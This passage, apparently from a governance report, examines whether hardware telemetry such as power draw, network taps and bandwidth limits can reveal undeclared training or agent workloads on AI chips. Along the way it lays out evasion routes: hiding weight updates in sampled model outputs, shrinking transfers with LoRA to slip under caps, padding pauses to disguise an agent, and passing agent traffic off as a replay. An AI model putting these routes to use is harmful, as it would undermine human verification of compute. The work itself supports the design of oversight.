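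The limit creates practical problems for honest operators. Loading the 810-gigabyte model at 125 kilobytes a second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. An operator could use those periods to exchange weight updates. Blocking outgoing data during them would prevent this without slowing the loading, which needs only incoming data. Services that generate images or video may also need more bandwidth than the limit allows. To stop pods from communicating by hidden radio, inspectors might have to enclose each one in a metal cage that blocks the signals.

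Training within a single pod is still possible. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 128 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. This is less than 1/700 of the 10²⁶ threshold but enough for a great deal of fine-tuning.

### Tapping the cables

Baker and colleagues consider two places for network taps, which copy traffic instead of limiting it. Taps on a chip's connections to its memory or to neighbouring chips would capture the most, but those links carry terabytes a second, and NVLink, which connects chips to each other, is proprietary. The connections between servers are easier to tap because they carry about 100 gigabytes a second and use more open designs, but taps there miss the traffic inside each server.

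Either way, there is too much data to store. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples of both the data and the kernels sent to the chips. Inspectors would re-run some of these samples on trusted machines, and if the chips encrypt their traffic, the owner would have to make the keys available on those machines. The inspectors would then have to show that the samples are consistent with the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

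Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the connections between a data centre and the outside world, to stop the owner from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. They leave taps between chips to future research.

Their device hashes everything that enters or leaves. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner has to keep the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility. The facility re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same output. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

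Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give the inspector and the owner each a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so they don't have to trust the same processor. The device also rewrites unused fields in the data packets and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the owner can't hide messages in those fields or in the packets' timing.

The device doesn't classify workloads, and it can't stop the owner from running undeclared training inside the building. But it records small transfers as reliably as large ones, which is an advantage over a traffic meter. Low-communication training between data centres would still need to send weight changes through the tapped cables, and the owner would have to explain them if an inspector chose their hashes.

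The owner might hide the changes in a model's answers instead. Language models choose words partly at random, and re-running a request doesn't always reproduce the answer exactly, so a small amount of hidden data could pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this amount at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

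Sending 40 megabits a second could be enough for low-communication training. The compressed Llama 3 exchange in Scher and Thiergart's example is 8.1 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send at that rate. If half the chips served users while the other half trained, it would take 54 minutes, enough time for about 520 training steps. This is close to the 500 steps between exchanges in the small DiLoCo experiment, though nobody has shown that the method works as well at this scale with so much compression.

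Making inference exactly reproducible would close most of this channel. Cankaya and colleagues report that some inference software already gives identical results on the same hardware with the same settings, and that DeepSeek has released software designed to do this for a large commercial model. The researchers haven't built or tested the device, but they expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

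## Reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference

Ordinary training uses text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which it first has to generate by running inference. One training run therefore contains a great deal of inference, and neither "training" nor "inference" describes the whole run.

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning after a model's main training, to make it better at mathematics, programming and using tools. This stage can take a lot of hardware. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports using about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips over four weeks for reinforcement learning on its Beam model.

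### From attempt to update

Each step begins with the rollout, in which the model generates several responses to each task in a batch. He, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *History Rhymes* that they usually generate 16 per task. On the chip, this is ordinary prefill and decode. If the task involves tools, each response comes from an agent loop.

Next, the system scores the responses. For a mathematics problem, software can compare the final answer with the correct one. For code, it can run tests, usually on ordinary processors. Some tasks need a second language model to judge the responses, which adds more inference.

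The last phase is the weight update. A common method called GRPO compares each response with the others for the same task:

advantage = (the response's score − the average score for the task) ÷ the standard deviation of those scores

If 4 of 16 responses are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer runs forward and backward passes on the responses, and the optimizer update makes responses like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 get the same score, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although generating it used its full share of computing, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

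The new weights go to the chips that will do the next rollout, and the cycle repeats.

### How much of the time is rollout

If the trainer uses each response once, rollout is only about a quarter of the arithmetic (2 operations per parameter for each token, against 6 for training). Rollout usually takes far more than a quarter of the time, because memory limits decoding speed and one long response can delay the whole batch.

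He and colleagues measured the split on 32-billion-parameter models. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did the same in *RollPacker* on a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 GPUs, and Gholipour and colleagues ran a smaller test based on records of commercial use. In all three studies, the weight update waited for the rollout to finish.

| Measured by | Setting | Rollout's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
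| He and colleagues | Code, responses of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Limit of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | Code, mathematics and tasks scored by a judge model, up to 16,000 tokens | 66% to 72% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary responses | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer reasoning | 58% |

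The token limits are maximums, and responses can be much shorter. Differences in response length probably explain much of the gap between the first two studies, which used the same training software, method and 16,000-token limit. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three-quarters of responses were no longer than about 1,100 tokens. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the average grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. The models also differed in size, so length may not be the only cause.

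Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to shorter responses. They also measured only the first 60 steps, so they may have missed some of the growth in response length that He and colleagues saw. The share has no single correct value, but longer reasoning raises it.

These figures are shares of time, and a chip may be idle for much of that time. He et al. found that the GPU that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the rollout, waiting for the others.

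### When the phases share chips

In the simplest arrangement, the same chips alternate between rollout and training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every GPU does this. During inference, each GPU's memory holds the KV cache, and the optimizer state stays in the host computer's memory. To start training, the system moves unfinished responses to the host and frees the cache.

A monitor that reads such a chip continuously has a good chance of noticing the training, because the chip runs both the backward pass and the optimizer update. Occasional checks are less reliable. In Gao and colleagues' runs, training took 21% to 23% of each step, so ten checks at random moments would have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once. If rollout takes 95% of the time, training takes at most 5%, and the chance falls to about 40% at most.

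Nobody has shown that the published classifiers work on reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among their workloads, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning. In the closest test, Kimpson hid training between periods of inference. The monitor caught episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, which is encouraging, but they were ordinary training of one very small model.

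### When rollout has its own machines

Large runs often use separate machines for rollout and training. This lets rollout continue while the trainer works, but the trainer then learns from some responses generated with older weights. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) warn that too much old data can make the model worse.

Reflection's system had up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, so about 82% of the chips only generated text. Even a perfect classifier would label those chips as inference, so an inspector who counted only the chips labelled as training would leave out most of the hardware in the run.

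If all the chips are in one place, inspectors can at least detect that some training is happening. A random sample of 20 chips from a cluster with these proportions would include at least one training chip about 98% of the time. But the sample wouldn't show which inference chips were generating rollouts for training and which were serving customers. And if the operator puts the rollout machines in another building, or rents them from another company, an inspector there would find only inference.

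GPUs can also switch jobs during a run. Tian and colleagues' system moves them between rollout and training within seconds, so a correct label may soon be out of date.

Checking that data flows in only one direction wouldn't help either. Scher and Thiergart mention an untried version of this check for a model whose layers are spread over several chips. Data could move from the early layers to the later ones, as inference requires, but gradients couldn't move back. A rollout machine would pass this check because it has no gradients to send.

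### Looking for new weights

Repeated delivery of new weights is probably the best clue that a machine is generating rollouts. A chatbot server may keep the model it loads at startup for weeks, but a rollout machine needs a fresh copy at least every few training steps, or it will generate attempts from an outdated model.

For a large model, each delivery contains a lot of data. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, so one copy at 16 bits is about a terabyte. If a group of rollout machines received a copy every ten minutes, it would receive an average of 1.7 gigabytes a second, far more than the 85 kilobytes a second that the 128-chip pod in Scher and Thiergart's example needed for its text.

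The deliveries could show up in several ways:

- **Network traffic.** Bursts of data about the size of the model arrive from the trainers, again and again. Software that groups machines by who communicates with whom, as LLMPrism does, might put the trainers and rollout machines in the same group.
- **Pauses.** If rollout waits for the new weights, many chips stop together. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, saw GPUs stalled by weight transfers for up to 27% of the running time in one commercial workload.
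- **Extra prefill.** New weights make the old KV cache out of date. In Beam's system, a response in progress keeps its cache, but at the next turn of the conversation the machine reprocesses everything so far. An ordinary service with prefix caching would avoid most of this work.
- **Changing fingerprints.** Shavit's proposed snapshots of the weights would keep changing on a rollout chip, even though the chip never trains anything.

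No one seems to have published a test of whether any of these clues can reveal reinforcement learning. Engineers study weight delivery to make it faster, and faster delivery weakens some of the clues. Jiang and colleagues' software cut the average stall by a factor of up to 42 compared with an existing system. In Reflection's system, machines adopt new weights at different times, so there may be no shared pause to detect.

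False alarms are also likely. A company that often switches models, or starts extra servers when demand rises, will load weights frequently for innocent reasons. An inspector could look for weights that arrive at regular intervals from machines that are training, but would need to observe both ends of the connection.

An operator could make the deliveries much smaller with LoRA. In the earlier example of 350 million added weights on a 70-billion-parameter model, each delivery would be 0.7 gigabytes instead of 140. That would also weaken Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit of 125 kilobytes a second between pods. The rollout pod would send out only text, and new LoRA weights could arrive in about 93 minutes. Reinforcement learning would be slow at that rate, and nobody has shown how well it would work, but no gradients would need to pass between the pods.

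Another possible sign is the way a rollout winds down. Gao and colleagues found that GPU use started near 80%, then fell to zero on one chip after another as the shorter responses finished. A busy chatbot would fill those gaps with new requests, but other large batches of inference wind down the same way. *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) treats reinforcement-learning rollouts, model evaluation and synthetic data generation as the same kind of work, with the same problem of idle chips at the end. The pattern suggests that nobody is waiting for individual answers, but it doesn't show what the answers are for.

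Even when an operator declares a training run, inspectors can have trouble checking it. One defence against a falsified record is to shuffle the training data, so that the operator can't arrange it to produce a chosen result. Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the model generates its data during training, because there is nothing to shuffle beforehand. Inspectors might instead check how the operator generated the data.

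### Other mixed cases

Synthetic training data is text that one model generates to train another. The chips that generate it do only inference, and they are less closely tied to training than they would be in reinforcement learning. They receive no updated weights, and the training may happen months later on someone else's hardware, with a file of text as the only link.

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher may write examples for the student to train on, which is another case of synthetic data. Reflection instead used distillation to combine two specialised versions of Beam by having the student generate responses. One of the two teachers assessed each token, and the answer got no separate score. The teachers did only forward passes and their weights never changed, so "inference" is the right label for their chips too.

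The teachers' output was unusual, though. For each token, the teacher sent the trainer a list of internal numbers, from which the trainer could calculate the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. If the list has 8,192 two-byte numbers, it takes up about 16 kilobytes per token, compared with about 2 bytes for the token itself. Someone measuring outgoing traffic might notice that the workload wasn't a chatbot, but no one has published a test of this either.

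Some models could also learn while they serve users. If the updates happen on the same chip, a classifier can look for them directly. Rahman and Tajdari included this among their disguises. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs caught 57% of it, and one trained on other disguises caught all of it, though diluted LoRA remained much harder to detect. If the updates happen on another machine, the serving chip runs only inference, as a rollout machine does.

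A chip may run inference before its operator has decided on every use of the output. A company could save its chatbot's answers to customers and decide a year later to train on the best ones. The hardware signals recorded when the chips generated those answers would be the same either way. "Inference" describes the computation on a chip, and to learn its purpose an inspector has to find out whether the output goes to a customer, a training run or both.

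## The hardware trace of one agent running alone

An agent should be easiest to recognise when nothing else is running on its chips. The batch then contains no other user's requests, so every burst of work and every pause comes from the agent. If the agent's loop leaves no distinctive trace here, it is unlikely to leave one on a shared server.

### Power during coding tasks

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent running alone. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and worked one at a time through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The researchers read each GPU's energy counter through NVML ten times a second.

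During an eight-hour period that the researchers selected, the two GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was running and about 150 watts while the agent waited for a tool. GPU utilization moved between nearly 100% and nearly zero. Shell commands made up 46.7% of the tool calls and often ran tests or other programs that left the GPUs mostly idle.

These swings look like a clear signature, but the GPUs can't have spent much time at the lower level. Their average over the whole run was 785 watts, close to the top of the range. If they were always at one of the two levels, then:

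785 = 800 × (1 − idle share) + 150 × idle share

idle share = (800 − 785) ÷ (800 − 150) = about 2%

The estimated idle share depends heavily on the upper power level. The same GPUs drew about 840 watts when solving mathematics problems, and using that figure instead gives an idle share of about 8%. The two levels also come from the selected eight hours, while the average covers the whole run. Even so, pauses probably took up a small part of the run. Luo and colleagues' energy figures imply an average of about 35 minutes per task, so the GPUs would have been idle for between about 50 seconds and three minutes per task.

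File reads, text searches and edits made up 44.5% of the tool calls, and on a local machine they often finish in well under a second. A monitor that reads NVML once a second, like Rahman and Tajdari's, would miss many of the pauses they cause. A current probe on the power cable is fast enough to record these pauses.

The trace also doesn't show how much freedom the agent had. At 35 minutes per task, the eight hours contained about 14 separate tasks, each with its own goal. Eight hours on one open-ended project could produce much the same trace. Turns tended to get longer as a task went on, so a sudden return to short turns might mark the start of a new task. But turns could also get shorter mid-project if the agent summarised its context to shorten it.

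### Sixty-three times the energy per token

The most striking number in the study is that the agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as a busy server. This sounds like an enormous difference between agents and ordinary inference, but most of it comes from running one request at a time. Luo and colleagues also had the model solve competition mathematics problems one by one, with no tools and no loop, and that was already 32 times as expensive as busy serving:

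| Workload | Energy per output token | Output tokens per second | Power of the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy server, 16 new requests a second | 0.92 joules | 1,494 | 1,375 watts |
| Mathematics, one problem at a time | 29.8 joules | About 48 | About 1,430 watts |
| Coding agent, one task at a time | 58.4 joules | About 24 | 1,406 watts |

(The power figure for mathematics and the token rate for the agent follow from the other numbers in their rows, since energy per token is power divided by tokens per second.)

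The chips use 32 times as much energy per token on single mathematics problems as on the busy server, because they read all the model's weights for one user's token instead of sharing that work among many users. The agent uses only about twice as much energy per token as the mathematics problems. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a model for a single user, whether or not the model is an agent.

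A power meter wouldn't show even the 63-fold difference, because the whole machine drew between 1,375 and about 1,430 watts in all three cases, a difference of 4%. The large differences are in the number of tokens, which neither a power meter nor NVML can count.

The remaining factor of 2 might be specific to agents. The agent took about 42 milliseconds per output token, compared with 21 for mathematics. If the GPUs were idle for 8% of the time, that would explain only about 3 of the extra 21 milliseconds, so they must have spent most of the rest computing. Luo and colleagues think the cause is prefill, which takes longer as the context grows. That would fit a server that recomputed much of the conversation at every turn, but they don't report whether prefix caching was on. If it was off, turning it on could remove much of the difference between the agent and the mathematics problems.

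Luo and colleagues also tested whether a model's extended reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, changes the power it needs. They ran the mathematics problems with this feature on and off. With it on, energy per token changed by less than 1%, but the model wrote 75% more tokens per problem on the harder set and 21% more on the easier one. A meter might therefore show that an answer took a long time, but not whether the model was reasoning or writing a long essay.

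### What happens in each turn

Yuan and colleagues studied the same kind of loop from the serving software's side. They used Claude Code to drive two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on two H100s. The agents worked on five benchmarks covering data analysis, software engineering, command-line work, and general questions that require web searches. They tested each model with extended reasoning on and off, and logged the timing of every model request and tool call.

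Between 84.6% and 99.5% of the agents' input tokens came from the prefix cache. As a result, decode took 91.0% to 98.6% of the model's running time, even though the average input was 54 to 560 times as long as the output. The average input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long if we count just the text that was new at each turn.

A worked example shows what this would look like on the chips. Suppose a 27-billion-parameter model has a context of 50,000 tokens, of which 49,000 are in the cache, and each of two chips performs 400 trillion operations a second during prefill. Leaving out attention:

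- Prefilling the 1,000 new tokens takes about 0.07 seconds.
- Writing a 300-token reply at 50 tokens a second takes 6 seconds.
- Without the cache, prefilling all 50,000 tokens would take about 3.4 seconds.

With caching, each turn is a very short burst of prefill followed by several seconds of decode. A short message in a long chatbot conversation produces the same sequence. Without caching, the burst is nearly 50 times as long and much easier to notice. The operator can change this part of the trace with a software setting, without changing the agent's behaviour.

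Yuan and colleagues' figures for decode apply only when the cached conversations fit in the GPUs' memory, so the researchers limited the number of agents running together. A single agent's cached conversation will usually fit on dedicated chips too.

Tools took between 2% and 29% of the total time. The share was highest, at 28.7%, when Gemma answered general questions, where the agent often had to wait for web pages. It reached 17.7% in software engineering. Depending on the work, pauses may therefore be more prominent than in Luo and colleagues' recording. They would also take up a larger share of the time on faster chips. If an agent spends 90 seconds on model calls and 10 seconds on tools, tools take up 10% of the time. Running the model five times as fast would raise that to 36%, because web pages and tests would take as long as before.

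However, the GPUs aren't necessarily idle during a tool call. Claude Code can start another agent, called a subagent, to handle part of the task, and Yuan and colleagues count the subagent's work as a tool call by the main agent. On the general questions, these calls lasted more than five minutes on average for Gemma with reasoning and more than fifteen for Qwen with reasoning. While the main agent waits, the subagent makes its own model calls, which may keep the GPUs busy.

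When several subagents run at once, they also fill one another's pauses. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that, without special labels in the requests, a session with several subagents looks the same as several unrelated conversations, even in records of individual requests, which contain far more detail than a power reading. So even an agent alone on its chips can look like a small group of users.

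### How long an agent runs

The number of turns isn't a reliable signature either. *KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026), which describes a system for saving power when serving agents, reports runs of 1 to 2,518 turns, with an average of 37. A one-turn run is a single prompt and answer, so it has no loop to detect.

Very long runs may only show that an agent is stuck. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one of Gemma's data-analysis runs without extended reasoning lasted 786 turns. On that benchmark, the model tried to edit files 2,757 times and kept retrying, though 95.4% of the attempts failed. With reasoning on, it averaged 18 turns per task. An inspector who used the number of turns to judge how open-ended an agent's goal was would have flagged the less capable version, which was failing at a small, well-defined job.

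### Other workloads with the same signals

These studies suggest several signals that a monitor could look for. Each has an ordinary cause that involves no agent:

| Signal | Cause in an agent loop | Another workload that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses between bursts of work | The agent waits for a tool | A person chats slowly, reading each reply before answering |
| Repeated short prefills | Each tool result adds a little text to a cached conversation | A person asks a series of questions about one long document |
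| A growing KV cache | The context gets longer at each turn | The model writes one very long answer |
| Turns that take longer and longer | The context takes more time to process | A long conversation continues on a server without prefix caching |
| Pauses that change character during a job | The agent reads files early on and runs programs later | A programmer asks a few quick questions, then tests code between later ones |
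| A sudden release of cache | The task is over | A person closes a long chat |

The growing cache is the least useful of these to someone who has only the chip's own readings, because NVML usually shows the same amount of memory in use whether the cache is full or empty. The cache might still have an indirect effect, because each decoding pass has to read it along with the weights. For the 13-billion-parameter model from the introduction, an 8,192-token cache adds 6.7 gigabytes to the 26 gigabytes of weights, so each pass takes about a quarter longer. The slowdown is smaller in newer models with compact caches, and a single long answer also causes it. The harder mathematics problems in Luo and colleagues' test took an average of 10,506 tokens with reasoning on, which is more than three and a half minutes of uninterrupted decoding with a growing cache.

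The change in pauses is inferred from Yuan and colleagues' observation that agents mostly read and search at the start of a task, then turn to running commands and editing files. On some benchmarks, reading and searching fell from 60–80% of tool calls in the first quarter of a run to almost none in the last quarter. But the pattern was much weaker on the general questions, where agents kept looking things up until the end. A monitor that relied on this pattern would detect some coding agents but miss research agents.

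Pauses seem more promising, because people can't reply as fast as software. If a model receives new input 50 milliseconds after finishing a reply, dozens of times in a row, no human is reading the replies, so pauses this short could rule out a slow chat. Measuring them would require a faster instrument than a once-a-second NVML reading, and the method would miss agents whose tools take as long to respond as a person does.

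Very short pauses show only that software is sending the requests, not that the model is choosing what happens next. Suppose a program translates a long contract one section at a time. After each section, it checks the formatting, adds the next section to the conversation so that the terminology stays consistent, and calls the model again. The chips show short pauses, repeated short prefills and a cache that grows until it is released at the end. All the main signals are present, but this is a bounded service with no agent loop, because a programmer fixed every step in advance and the job stops at the last section.

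SemiAnalysis replays recorded agent sessions to test how well serving systems handle them. During a replay, a server can process the same prompts at the same intervals with no agent deciding what to do and no tools running. If the replay is exact, the chips do the same work as in the original session, so a classifier that reads only the chips' signals would have to label both the same way and would be wrong about one of them.

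Combining signals could still help identify an agent. An inspector who knows that a customer runs either a simple chatbot or a coding agent may be able to tell which. This is much harder if the customer could be running any program that calls a model. An operator who wants to hide an agent could also add random delays or give the GPUs other work during the pauses. Because Luo and colleagues' recording shows so little idle time to fill, this might add far less overhead than the disguises for training that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

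### No published agent classifier

No published classifier appears to use chip telemetry to separate agents from other inference. The classifiers by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp both put all inference in one category.

*AGFT* (2025) describes software that saves energy by adjusting a GPU's clock speed to suit the requests it is serving. The software distinguishes inference workloads with long inputs from those with long outputs, using measurements such as how much new text the server processes and how full its KV cache is. An agent's requests may fall into either group, but so may those of a person who uploads a book or asks for a long story.

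The nearest result involving agents comes from *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Timing on a shared GPU could distinguish two known settings of one agent on tasks the researchers had measured beforehand. They didn't compare agents with anything else.

Adapting Kimpson's method by recording a bounded service as the permitted work would not be enough to detect an agent, because the method scores each five-second window separately. Kimpson's monitor was trained to accept decode, prefill and idle periods, and an agent's use of the chip consists of exactly those three. If each window looks normal, the monitor cannot detect that the windows come in an unusual order.

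An agent might also set off the monitor because it starts decoding again after every tool call. Across five recordings of permitted decoding, the monitor flagged only five of 850 windows, and each was the first window of its recording. This could mean that starting to decode looks different from continuing. If so, an agent might cause more flags than a steady service, as might a person having a slow chat. Kimpson tested neither case.

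The training detectors also use short windows, such as the 30 seconds in Rahman and Tajdari's main test. If a 35-minute coding task has 40 turns, a new turn begins about every 53 seconds, and many windows won't contain a complete turn. An agent detector would probably need to follow the chips for many minutes and record the sequence of bursts and pauses, with the length of each. Researchers could build such a detector with existing equipment.

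How well such a detector appeared to work would depend largely on which workloads it had to distinguish from agents. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a set of speed tests for agent serving, points out that existing inference benchmarks mostly use simple, single-turn chatbot exchanges. Distinguishing those from a coding agent with dozens of turns should be fairly easy, so a high score would be weak evidence that the detector could recognise agents in general. A fair test would run the same model on the same chips and compare agents with slow human conversations, scripted workflows and long single answers. It would also use agent programs and types of task that were left out of training, since a detector trained on Claude Code fixing software might have learned to recognise only that combination.

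Governance researchers don't expect this kind of monitoring soon. *Beyond Training* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms for governing inference by readiness, with categories modelled on Ansari's. It rates monitoring power and cost during inference as speculative, the lowest of its four grades, and notes that no vendor offers it as a product. It gives a near-term rating to classifying workloads by logging which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates, but those logs come from inside the model's computation, so an inspector with only a power probe couldn't obtain them.

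## Why the trace fades on servers that batch many users

Commercial services rarely give an agent a chip to itself. With continuous batching, the chip works on other users' requests while one agent waits for a tool, so a pause that would be obvious on a dedicated machine may not appear in the readings.

### How the pauses cancel out

Suppose N agents share a server, and each needs it for a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. On average, Np of them need it at once, and the standard deviation of that number is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative fluctuation in load:

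relative fluctuation = √((1 − p) ÷ (pN))

If each agent needs the server half the time, the fluctuation is 100% for one agent, 10% for 100 agents and 1% for 10,000.

Zhu and colleagues' logs from 43 developers using coding agents give more realistic values of p. The model was working for 41% of the time taken to answer a request, and tools were running for most of the rest. Over whole sessions, including the hours when the developer was reading, thinking or away, the model was working only 3.3% of the time.

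| Share of time each agent needs the server | 1 agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 41% (while answering a request) | 120% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 3.3% (over a whole session) | 541% | 54% | 5.4% |

The percentages in the last row are much higher because few of the agents are active at once, only about 330 out of 10,000.

The trace also fades when many servers share a meter. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which describes a way to generate realistic power traces for inference, reports that the relative fluctuation in power fell from 58% for a single server to 13% for a whole site.

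The formula assumes that agents act independently, which isn't quite true. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial inference platform and found daily and weekly rhythms. It also found that many users of one popular model became active within the same few days. If the loads of any two agents have a correlation of just 0.01, the fluctuation for 10,000 agents that each need the server half the time is about 10% instead of 1%, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

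These shared ups and downs remain after averaging, but they mostly reflect when people use the service. A rush of chatbot users at nine in the morning would raise the load in much the same way as a rush of coding agents.

### Power stops rising before the server is full

A power meter also misses much of the fluctuation that averaging leaves behind. Luo and colleagues sent ordinary chatbot prompts to a 27-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and gradually raised the request rate:

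| Requests per second | Power of the two GPUs | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 watts | 401 |
| 2 | 756 watts | 595 |
| 4 | 792 watts | 1,158 |
| 8 | 800 watts | 1,449 |
| 16 | 802 watts | 1,494 |

Going from 4 to 16 requests a second raised output by 29% but power by only 1.3%, probably because each read of the model's weights serves every request in the batch.

Suppose the request rate on this server rises by 12% from 4 requests a second, which is about the fluctuation to expect from 100 agents. If power rises evenly between the measured points, the server's draw of about 800 watts increases by about 1 watt. An inspector would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary sensor error.

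Each added request raises power draw much more when the load is low. Going from 1 to 2 requests a second added 94 watts. An agent that keeps working overnight, when few other people are using the server, may therefore leave a clearer trace than in the afternoon. These figures are averages for steady loads on one server with one model, so power may level off at a different point on other machines.

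### What batching leaves visible

Long prompts can still stand out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, measured the power of a consumer GPU handling about 20 requests at a time. Most prompts were short, but 15% were between about 5,500 and 15,500 tokens. The GPU came close to its maximum power almost only while processing the long ones.

Splitting long prompts into chunks blurs this signal without removing it. When the server processed them 512 tokens at a time, power changed about 35% more slowly on average, but the peak stayed the same and the GPU spent more time near it. With only six requests in progress, chunking slowed the changes by 7%, because there was less other work to mix with the chunks.

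Most steps in an agent loop have a short prefill. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median step added 875 new tokens, slightly fewer than in the earlier example, where prefill took about 0.07 seconds. The power reading on Li and colleagues' GPU updated only about twice a second, so it would blend such a short burst with the chip's other work.

When an agent session does cause a long prefill, it is often because a person has returned after a long break. By then the server has discarded the cached conversation and has to process it again. Developers started about 10% of the steps in Zhu and colleagues' logs, but those steps accounted for about half of the tokens the servers had to process without the cache. About 97% of those tokens were old context. The most visible event in an agent session may therefore be a developer returning after a break, and someone reopening a long chatbot conversation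 would cause the same kind of prefill.

Many sessions together can also produce an effect that averaging doesn't remove. In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) studied servers handling agent-like sessions, with repeated calls, growing contexts and pauses averaging five seconds. A burst of 200 extra sessions forced the server to discard the caches of sessions that were waiting for tools. When those sessions returned, the server had to process their whole contexts again. This lengthened the queue, and the server discarded more caches during the longer wait.

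After the burst, every turn missed the cache, so the server processed about 11,100 tokens per turn instead of 551. In all 30 main test runs, it stayed in this state until the end of the run, about two hours later. It handled the same steady load without trouble when there was no burst. A chip doing 20 times as much prefill per turn would probably have a noticeably different power trace, but Valse and Jannesari didn't measure power.

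This collapse would be weak evidence that a server is running agents. The tests produced it without any agent, using sessions of random tokens and a timer in place of tools. A commercial operator would try to prevent the collapse because it makes the service very slow. In the same tests, limiting the number of sessions admitted at once prevented it every time.

### The same work without an agent

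The fact that a timer and random tokens can imitate agents points to a limit that would remain even with perfect sensors and no other users. The argument goes like this:

1. The chip's work depends on the tokens it receives, when they arrive and what is already in its cache.
2. In an agent loop, the software that runs the tool and sends the next request is separate from the model's computation, and may be on another machine.
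3. A fixed script, or sometimes a person, could send the same tokens at the same times.
4. Therefore, a chip that is serving an agent can produce the same readings as a chip that isn't.

A chip's work depends partly on whether requests begin with the same text, as well as on their length and scheduling. *AgentPerfBench* states that only length and scheduling affect serving speed, so random tokens can replace real text, but its own tests show that matching the lengths isn't enough. In the later turns of coding sessions, response times with synthetic text differed from the real ones by 31% on average. The error fell to 3.2% when the synthetic sessions also shared an opening of 1,024 tokens, as real ones do, because the server could then reuse its cache in the same way.

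The text itself can also affect how much power the chip draws. An exact replay avoids all these problems by sending the original text and making the model produce the original answers. Temperature and sensor noise would still make the two recordings differ slightly, but no more than two recordings of the same agent session would.

Most current systems separate the loop from the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes agent applications as combining language models on GPUs with tools that run on ordinary processors or over a network. It also distinguishes applications in which the model directs the steps from those in which a programmer set them in advance.

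Running everything on one machine doesn't usually change what the accelerator does. The agent software runs on the host's ordinary processor and sends the accelerator the same requests it would have sent over a network. An inspector could also examine the host, but the evidence for the loop would then come from the host, not the accelerator.

The case is harder when an agent's tools also use the accelerator. If an agent ran a simulation on the same GPU between model calls, the readings would show language-model work alternating with something quite different. That might be a useful clue, though a script could alternate between the same two programs. If someone put the loop's control code on the accelerator, a monitor that recorded every instruction, as in the FlexHEG proposal, might find it. The argument therefore applies to power, memory and similar readings, and doesn't rule out evidence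 from the instructions themselves.

A script can easily send the same requests as an agent if it has a recording of the agent's session. *AgentPerfBench* sends each recorded turn as soon as the previous one finishes, so it leaves out the time that tools took, but adding a timer would restore those pauses. A person would imitate the agent less convincingly, because people are too slow to match its shortest pauses.

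Almost nobody replays agent sessions except to test servers, so an agent-like trace may still be good evidence in ordinary circumstances. But an operator accused of running an undeclared agent could claim to be running a scripted workflow, and the chip's readings couldn't disprove the claim.

The same argument doesn't apply to training. A script that made a chip repeat all the computations of a training run would itself train a model, because the chip would write new weights.

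### Real agent traffic does look different

The best reply to the replay argument is that inspectors rarely need to rule out every imaginable cause. Agents may use models so differently from other customers that a classifier could be right most of the time. Zhu and colleagues' logs and Nixon and colleagues' year of general traffic suggest how large the differences are:

| | Coding agents (Zhu and colleagues) | General service (Nixon and colleagues) |
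|---|---|---|
| Size | 357,161 model calls in about 4,300 sessions | 6.12 billion requests |
| Average input | About 154,000 tokens | About 5,800 tokens |
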